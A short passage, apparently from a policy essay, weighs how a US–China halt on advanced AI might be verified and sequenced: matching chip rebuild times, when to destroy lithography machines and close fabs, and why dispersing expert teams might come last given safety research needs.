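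The United States and China would have to match rebuild times as well as numbers of chips. If both countries shredded their chips, China might restart production sooner than the United States, which depends on Taiwan, unless China's AI production lines had already closed.

Destroying lithography machines and closing advanced fabs could wait for the five-year review that Finke proposes. By then inspectors would know more about hidden chips, and governments would know whether they wanted a halt lasting decades. Removing the machines could add years of warning if inspectors had narrowed the possible number of hidden chips to a few thousand, but if a state might still have tens of thousands, the money would be better spent on finding the chips.

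Dispersing expert teams could come last, because safety research needs some of the same people. In Gan's example, requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research makes the agreement last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because it makes continued cooperation safer and cheating less attractive.
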